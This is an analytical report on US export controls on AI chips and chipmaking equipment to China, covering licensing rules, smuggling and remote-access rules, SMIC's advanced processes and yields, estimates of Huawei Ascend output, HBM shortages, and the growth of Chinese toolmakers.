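The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to October 2025.

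President Trump announced that December that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. If a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

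The exporter has to accept several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

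The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chip arrives. BIS still presumes denial of licences for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur, even though the rule is meant to limit China's computing power.

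BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The Chinese government was again reluctant to let companies buy the chips, and by late February 2026 Nvidia had approval for small quantities but no revenue from them.

Blackwell chips exceed both limits in the January rule, so BIS reviews license applications for them with a presumption of denial. No statute forbids the sale, however. The administration reversed its position on the H20 within three months, and it could do the same with Blackwell unless Congress prevents it.

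### Smuggled chips, rented chips and dies from TSMC

Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a country with looser controls, then send them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with 140,000 as the central figure. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, traders' claims and online advertisements.

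The cases that reach court are smaller. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A year later they charged the head of a Chinese electronics company with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, has denied wrongdoing.

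On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter reports the sales. In the rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. The rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and which would have required licences for these chips worldwide.

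Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. A Chinese company needed a licence to own the chips in another country, but it could generally pay a local data centre to use them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. There is no reliable total for such deals.

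The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, so the Jakarta deal would be roughly seven times the threshold.

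Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A company could still rent 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres without reaching the limit. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run trained models for many users.

Existing arrangements need a licence by 17 February 2027. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, but not to the systems that recommend products or videos to users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't amount to a ban. The rule also takes positions on whether earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster consider some of those positions contestable. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury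 and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

The largest known leak came through TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

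Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Other estimates are close to three million. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and the think tank reported that about three quarters of the processors worked after packaging. Two million dies would therefore yield some 750,000 processors, with as much TPP as 570,000 H100s. That is about four times the central estimate for smuggling in one year, although Huawei's software and memory supply determine how much of that computing power Chinese companies can use.

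### What foundries have to check

A foundry has trouble telling how powerful a customer's chip will be. Contracts may stop it from analysing the design, and another company may later package several dies together. Before 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance thresholds, and a customer could lie about its chip.

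The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer is a restricted data-centre chip. They need a licence to deliver it unless they can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorised".
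- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while an ordinary phone processor may have fewer than 30 billion. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

To count as authorised, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries and have no Chinese parent company. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 it has had to apply for full approval as well, and its interim status lapses 180 days after it applies.

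These checks would probably have stopped the Sophgo order, because a Chinese designer could not have been authorised and TSMC would have had to verify the transistor count of the finished package. They work less well against a front company in Taiwan or Europe that hides its Chinese owners. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. The checks also depend a good deal on enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that in August 2026 a House member was still urging the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers.

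### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so members attach other legislation to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text released on 8 December 2026, also contains acts on forests and water projects. Its export-control measures come from three bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

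Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe four measures on chips:

- The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips.
- Companies would have to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

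BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell chips and already requires licences for large rentals, so the bill would change little at first. It would mainly take some decisions away from the administration. A president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for Chinese concessions would have to wait 18 months or persuade Congress to change the law. The biggest practical change would be tracking. Export controls now depend mostly on what buyers say about where chips will go, and a reliable location check would show when a server had left Singapore.

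The AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's version of the defence bill since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The three bills gained support in early December, after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The House had not yet voted, and the defence bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

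### Why chip controls and tool controls depend on each other

Even if no Nvidia processor reached China, Huawei could still design its own. TSMC could not legally make it, so Huawei would turn to SMIC, which would need scanners, etching machines and inspection tools. If SMIC could buy as many of the best tools as it wanted, the ban on Nvidia's chips would mainly give Huawei a protected market. BIS relied on this reasoning from the start, arguing that making chips above the 2022 thresholds was extremely difficult without American technology and tools, so restricting those would keep China from replacing the chips it could no longer import.

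Tool controls lose much of their value if China can buy the chips instead. Under the cap on H200 sales, up to 500,000 could go to China if American customers had received a million. Those chips would have the combined TPP of about 660,000 Ascend 910Cs. A few licences could therefore give China more computing power than SMIC might produce in a year or more of difficult multi-patterning. The TSMC dies similarly gave Huawei processors that no Chinese fab had to make.

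Nvidia and some officials in the Trump administration argue that selling chips to China weakens its chip industry. A Chinese company that buys H200s and writes its software for them has less reason to buy from Huawei, whose revenue pays for better chips and indirectly for better Chinese fabs. Beijing has tried to discourage companies from buying the H20 and H200, which suggests that Chinese officials worry about this effect.

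The argument depends on what limits Huawei's sales. An imported chip may replace a Chinese one if Huawei has trouble finding customers, but it adds to China's total if Huawei can sell every processor SMIC makes. The second case seems more likely for now, because Chinese demand for AI computing is very large and the government can direct buyers to Huawei. If so, selling the H200 helps Chinese AI developers immediately and does little to hold back Chinese fabs.

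Wrongly allowing the export of a tool also has longer-lasting effects than wrongly allowing the export of a chip. A processor loses most of its competitive value within several years, and Washington can stop the next shipment. A scanner may go on printing chips for decades, and SMIC already owns many of the immersion machines it would need to make advanced chips.

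## What has China made with the machines it bought?

SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips since 2022 without EUV machines, and its newest process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 6-nanometre one. China has enough immersion scanners to print far more wafers of advanced chips than its fabs produce. Huawei probably made about 800,000 AI processors in 2025, and its output now seems to depend more on memory, yield and what SMIC chooses to make than on how many scanners China has.

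### From a Bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9030

SMIC says little about its advanced processes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying products and taking the chips apart. According to TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, analysts found the first 7-nanometre SMIC chip in 2022, in a Bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa. A mining chip is small and repeats one simple circuit, so it can be worth making even if the fab has to throw many of them away.

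In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. Its processor, the Kirin 9000S, was a harder test for SMIC, which made it on a second 7-nanometre process, N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports the view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's first 7-nanometre process. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC also used American chipmaking equipment to make the processor.

SMIC's latest process, N+3, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, though some in the industry call it a 5-nanometre process. N+3's features were considerably larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre chips.

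Ahmad and Wagner (2026) published the most detailed measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* Their team at the research firm SemiAnalysis sliced through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on its 6-nanometre process, then measured the structures under an electron microscope. They used the size of two standard circuits to calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC. They think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million, roughly the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which dates from 2020.

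SMIC needs a more complex process to reach this density. Its tightest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, so it has to apply self-aligned patterning twice to make them. TSMC's are about 40 nanometres apart and need it only once. The Huawei chip also uses far more power than the best phone processors. Apple's low-power cores do 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core on less than a quarter of the electricity. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and part from SMIC's process.

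A teardown is good evidence of what a fab can make, but it doesn't show how many chips the fab scrapped to get a working one or how many wafers it processes in a month.

### What a yield figure means

SMIC does not publish yields for its advanced processes. TechInsights warned of yield problems with N+3, and Tom's Hardware explained that yield in the wiring layers can collapse once alignment errors exceed the design's tolerance. In March 2025, the trade press estimated that as few as one in five of SMIC's "5 nm" chips worked, but this was a projection because no N+3 phone was on sale yet.

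A yield also means little without the size of the chip, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across the wafer, then:

**share of good dies = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)**

The research group Epoch AI gives an example. If 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The 70% is an assumption, but it shows how one process can have a good yield and a terrible one at the same time. It implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which gives these results for a 300-millimetre wafer:

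| Chip | Area of one die | Dies per wafer | Share that work | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies per processor) | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C (two dies per processor) | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Real yields for AI processors could be higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

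The table shows a possible reason Huawei made its 2026 processor smaller and less powerful than the 910C. Before packaging losses, one wafer provides enough dies for 7 of the older processors or 25 of the new ones. Each new processor has two thirds of the 910C's total processing performance (TPP), so a wafer of them provides about 2.4 times as much TPP as a wafer of 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, took the drop in performance as a possible sign that Chinese fabs were struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

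### How many advanced wafers?

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this forecast conservative. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies had heard from industry sources that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

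Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, from February 2026, gives a much lower number. Its two unnamed sources said the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

Both figures could be roughly right if one is for installed capacity and the other is for finished wafers. A new production line can take a long time to reach its planned output. SMIC avoids describing any of its sites as "advanced", an executive told Nikkei Asia, so there is no official figure to check them against.

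Advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business on either estimate. AnySilicon reports that SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was about 1.1 million 200-millimetre-equivalent wafers a month. That equals about 490,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced chips, so the estimates of 20,000 and 60,000 would be about 4% and 12% of the total. SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 of these larger wafers a month during that quarter, for chips of all kinds. At that pace it would add 64,000 in two years, less than the 80,000 China would need to reach its target for advanced chips alone.

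Other fabs are meant to supply part of the increase. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, could be making several thousand 7-nanometre-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open in 2025 and 2026.

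### How many AI processors has Huawei made?

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year, and GuruFocus' *Huawei's 7nm Chip Stalls Expose China's AI Weakness* (2025) used the same number. Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. SemiAnalysis estimated 2025 output of all Ascend models at 805,000, The Decoder reported.

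| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | – | Government assessment, method not public |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | 600,000 | Huawei's plans for the 910C only |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory | Supply of dies and memory, all models |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Supply of memory, all models |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | Deliberately generous assumption |

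The Council on Foreign Relations chose 800,000 because that was double the highest public estimate it knew of, while Epoch AI considers 800,000 the most likely figure. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from differences in what is counted.

Production figures can be confusing because some count dies and others count processors. Bloomberg's sources also said Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so if a quarter of the processors were lost in packaging, that would give 600,000 processors. This matches Bloomberg's other figure, though the 1.6 million covered the whole Ascend line and the match may be partly luck.

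Huawei's 2025 output relied heavily on its stock of dies from TSMC. An estimate of what Chinese fabs could make on their own would therefore be much lower than a count of what Huawei shipped, which may explain Kessler's figure.

For 2026 the main difference is memory. In SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), the forecast of a fall to about 300,000 processors assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and that neither smugglers nor Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Epoch AI builds its 1.5 million from four parts:

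- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 of the older 910Cs, with stockpiled and smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The processors with Chinese HBM total 240,000, close to the SemiAnalysis forecast. The two firms differ mainly on how well Huawei has worked around the shortage.

Epoch AI's total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expectations, but the mix of chips is uncertain. A news report reposted on SemiWiki put the production goal for the 950DT at about 100,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. Using that goal instead, the total would be closer to 1.3 million. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei conceded in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

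### How much could the scanners print?

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute used the number of scanners China bought to estimate how many wafers it could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese customers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so they bought about 90. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour and runs every hour of the year makes 2.4 million passes (275 × 8,760). From this, Fedasiuk and Torres concluded that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7-nanometre-class wafers.

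Ninety machines at that rate make 217 million passes a year. The number of wafers depends on how many times each one goes through an immersion scanner, which Fedasiuk and Torres don't give. They count about 80 lithography steps per wafer. If all of those steps used immersion machines, the extra exposures for critical layers would bring the total to roughly 90 to 115 passes per wafer, and the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year. But fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper dry machines. The count of 80 also comes from a 2016 article, written before any chipmaker used EUV in production, so it may already include the extra exposures. At 60 immersion passes per wafer, the machines could process 3.6 million wafers a year.

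The arithmetic behind "several million" is therefore correct, but it assumes that scanners never stop. In practice, they lose time waiting for wafers, switching between products, running tests and undergoing repairs. Many of the 90 also went to companies that make memory or older logic chips. The table varies these assumptions, using illustrative values for the middle and low cases because no fab publishes the real ones.

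| | Near the ceiling | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the theoretical maximum speed | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Machines making advanced logic | 90 | 45 | 18 |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Advanced wafers a month | 301,000 | 79,000 | 18,000 |
| Yield of 910C dies | 60% | 40% | 18% |
| 910C processors a year, if nothing else limited output | 65 million | 11 million | 1.2 million |

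The production in the first column can't be real, because it would require the equivalent of three fifths of SMIC's capacity and yield eleven times as many processors as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. The low case is close to Nikkei Asia's figure for actual wafer output. Of the three assumptions that determine the number of wafers, the share of machines assigned to advanced logic makes the biggest difference and is the one outsiders know least about.

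Even so, the low case supports Fedasiuk and Torres's more modest claim that China's scanners can print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wanted for 2026. At 14 good dies per wafer, that takes about 9,500 wafers a month, roughly half the low case's output. The low case also counts only the machines bought in one year, while China has several hundred.

Calculating how many scanners a given output requires is more informative. Under the middle case's assumptions about speed and passes, making 20,000 advanced wafers a month takes 11 scanners, and making 45,000 takes 26. Under the low case's assumptions, the figures are 20 and 45. Either way, a few dozen scanners are enough for all the advanced logic China reportedly makes, so the great majority of its immersion machines must be used for something else.

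This gap makes it unlikely that a general shortage of immersion machines explains Huawei's low output. It doesn't mean that hundreds of scanners are idle or that SMIC could switch them all to AI chips. SMIC can't use a scanner in a memory company's fab unless that company gives it up, and the most demanding layers need the scanners with the best overlay, which are only part of the fleet.

### Memory, wafers or yield?

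HBM is the best-documented limit. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the American controls of December 2024. If Huawei got 80% of them, it had about 166 million gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the processors Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including losses in packaging. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 by assuming that smuggled memory met part of the demand in 2025. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

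Once its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is gone, Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory makers and smugglers. CXMT, the largest Chinese producer of DRAM, was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But it takes about five months to get from starting a memory wafer to shipping a finished processor, and other Chinese chip designers want the memory too.

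Huawei responded by designing a processor, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a query, when a model reads the user's text, because that stage depends more on calculation than on memory speed. Doing without HBM lets Huawei ship more processors, but they are less useful for generating long answers.

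It also puts pressure back on SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Liang and Li don't compare SMIC's capacity with memory supply, so their argument is compatible with an HBM shortage. But SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck, because Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

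Whether that prediction held depends on which estimate of capacity is correct. At the illustrative yields above, and with one processor in five lost in packaging, the 950s in Epoch AI's forecast would take about 4,400 wafers a month. The 910Cs would take another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies, and less if Huawei still had some from TSMC. Thirty million phone processors a year would add 7,800. In total, Huawei would need between 12,000 and 18,500 wafers a month. If SMIC can make 45,000, it could supply Huawei and still serve other customers. If China makes fewer than 20,000, Huawei would use most of them, and the other chipmakers waiting for capacity would get very little.

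Two people told Nikkei Asia that the government already decides how much capacity each chip designer gets, which suggests that advanced wafers are scarce. Nikkei Asia's interviewees also said the key bottleneck was the quality and quantity of SMIC's output. For 2026, it is most likely that HBM limits how many of its best processors Huawei can make, and that the supply of good logic dies limits how many processors China can make in total.

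If SMIC raised its yield of 910C dies, the share that work, from 18% to 36%, it would double its output without buying another machine. A fab with a low yield also needs more etching, deposition and inspection equipment for each working chip, because wafers that produce few good chips occupy those machines for just as long.

Shortages of tools other than scanners have held SMIC back. According to Wccftech, the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that SMIC overcame a key obstacle to expanding 7-nanometre production by acquiring American deposition and other equipment. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that equipment restrictions still made rapid expansion difficult. Neither source identifies the tools now in shortest supply. A fab needs its different tools in the right proportions, so a shortage of one kind of inspection machine could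 leave scanners idle.

Ordinary chips also compete for machines. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. Much of its growth comes from chips that support AI systems without doing the calculations, such as power-management chips. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) quotes an industry analyst who describes processes of 28 nanometres and above as SMIC's core range. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips again beat expectations in the third quarter.

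SMIC would give up profitable business if it converted a line to AI chips with a poor yield, but the Chinese government can order or pay it to do so. The use of scanners for ordinary chips therefore limits AI chip output less firmly than a lack of HBM, which Beijing cannot fix by giving an order.

### How machines for older chips came to make advanced ones

Chinese fabs had time to stockpile scanners. The United States restricted its own companies' sales in October 2022, but the Dutch government did not control exports of ASML's NXT:1980i series until September 2024. Most of the roughly 90 scanners that Chinese companies bought that year belonged to this series, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The purchases were legal, and many of the buyers did make older chips.

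With multi-patterning, a scanner bought for 28-nanometre chips can print 7-nanometre ones. The scanner may not have to move, because its owner can switch to making more advanced chips. Hua Hong was known for older chips before it started its 7-nanometre line. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the group at the government's direction. Nobody has shown publicly which scanners Hua Hong uses for that line, but its case shows the weakness of a licence based on what a buyer makes at the time of the sale.

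A buyer can also move a machine to another fab. American rules or the conditions of a Dutch licence may restrict such a transfer, but officials can enforce those limits only if they find out about the move.

Some fabs have also improved their machines. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained better wafer stages, lenses and sensors on the secondary market, and that independent engineers had installed them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains that the main benefit is better overlay, which lets a fab scrap fewer multi-patterned wafers. According to Fudzilla, SMIC and Huawei both run 7-nanometre lines on older ASML scanners, but it is unclear whether either got the full set of upgrades.

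These upgrades undermine a control based on a machine's specifications when it leaves the factory. The NXT:1980Di falls just outside the American top tier, so even a small improvement could turn it into a machine that ASML could have sold only under stricter rules. The Dutch controls on upgrades can't stop owners from using parts that are already in China or come from dismantled machines elsewhere.

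ASML is still allowed to maintain the scanners, but not to improve them much. Fortune reported in 2024 that after the American rules of 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but its Dutch and Japanese engineers could continue to service many machines. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that with this support, the scanners could stay in use indefinitely.

It is uncertain how quickly output would fall without ASML's support, because no large fleet of modern scanners has had to run without its maker's help. If longer repairs cut the machines from 70% of their theoretical speed to 50%, a fab line making 45,000 advanced wafers a month would need 36 scanners instead of 26. China could probably take the extra ten from the several hundred it owns, or strip some for parts, and makers of ordinary chips would bear much of the loss.

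Lost precision would be harder to make up for than lost operating hours. Without proper calibration and parts, a scanner's overlay (how accurately it aligns one layer with another) can worsen long before the machine breaks down, and multi-patterning leaves little room for error. Independent engineers who can install a wafer stage can presumably do some of this work, but there is no public evidence that they could keep a whole fleet accurate enough for N+3. Advanced production therefore depends more on ASML's servicing than ordinary production does, although advanced production uses only a small share of the machines.

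## Do the controls slow China's toolmakers or spur them on?

The controls have probably both slowed China's toolmakers and spurred them on. Chinese fabs buy a much larger share of their tools at home than in 2022, especially for etching and deposition, but Chinese toolmakers have lost legal access to many foreign parts and engineers. In lithography, SMIC is testing a Chinese immersion scanner, and a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen produces light but has made no chips. Nobody has yet estimated convincingly how far these companies would have come without the controls.

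### Why a ban might help Chinese toolmakers

A chipmaker takes a risk when it tries an unproven machine, because one bad tool can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML or Lam Research has little reason to try a local rival. But a toolmaker can find many of its machine's faults only when a fab runs real wafers through it. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, describes how TSMC's and ASML's engineers worked as one team on EUV. Chinese toolmakers had no such partner. The forecast cites a Chinese executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese scanner in its fab.

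Beijing can subsidise toolmakers, but it has found it much harder to find them willing customers. An export ban removes the foreign alternative, so fabs have to buy local tools and help improve them, and the toolmakers can spend the revenue on engineers. After some years their machines may be good enough to sell without protection, perhaps abroad as well.

ASML's managers often argue that the controls spur China's toolmakers on. In May 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, compared China to someone left in a desert without food and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" (Global Times, *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools*, 2026). In October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*,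 2026). ASML has an interest in saying this, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the argument is still plausible.

The memory maker YMTC, for example, got roughly half of its fab equipment from American suppliers before the US restrictions of 2022. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

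### Why access might help them more

China set targets for making its own chipmaking tools more than two years before the first modern American chip controls, which were imposed on the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes the targets from an official Chinese roadmap of September 2015. Half of China's 90-nanometre lithography machines were to be Chinese-made by 2020. China was then to make immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

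Trade with foreign companies also helped Chinese toolmakers. Until October 2022 they could generally buy American components and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers trained Chinese fabs to get the most out of their equipment, and industry sources told CSIS that the toolmakers sometimes also did contract research on advanced processes. China came to dominate solar cells, and the equipment for making them, without American controls. Its electric car industry developed in a similar way, and Tesla built up Chinese suppliers that now also serve its rivals.

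Official ambition alone achieved little in lithography, though. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state had backed since 2002, sold hardly any of its 90-nanometre scanners, so China must have missed the 2020 target by a wide margin. The solar comparison is also weak, because a solar cell is far easier to make than an advanced chip.

CSIS accepts that the ZTE case changed attitudes in government and business. In 2019, YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC yet. This supports the argument that controls backfire, but if fear of future controls was enough to start the campaign, lifting the present ones would not necessarily end it.

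### What Chinese fabs buy now

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites data from the Chinese chip industry's own association, which show that local companies supplied 35% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2025, compared with roughly 10% in 2022. The earlier figure is close to the 9.6% that CSIS calculated for 2023, though the investment research firm Bernstein estimated 15%.

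The 2025 share varied by type of tool:

- etching and deposition: more than 40%
- metrology, the instruments that measure wafers: 25%
- lithography: 18%, mostly machines for older chips and for packaging.

No comparable breakdown seems to exist for the years before 2022, so it's unclear which type of tool gained most after the controls.

The 35% figure may be too high. Chinese fabs spend roughly $45 billion a year on equipment, and 35% of that is nearly $16 billion, about three times the annual revenue of Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker. The share also rises when imports fall. If Chinese toolmakers sold $10 billion of equipment two years running while imports fell from $40 billion to $30 billion, their share would rise from 20% to 25% without higher sales. Something like this has probably happened, because fabs stockpiled foreign tools in 2023 and 2024 and total spending fell back in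 2025.

Even so, China's toolmakers are growing. Naura had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times the 6.05 billion it made in all of 2020, and Tom's Hardware ranks it fifth in the world by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which makes cleaning equipment, reported revenue of $901 million for the year. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company founded in 2021, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025 and reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan in orders by September. But in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and YMTC jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

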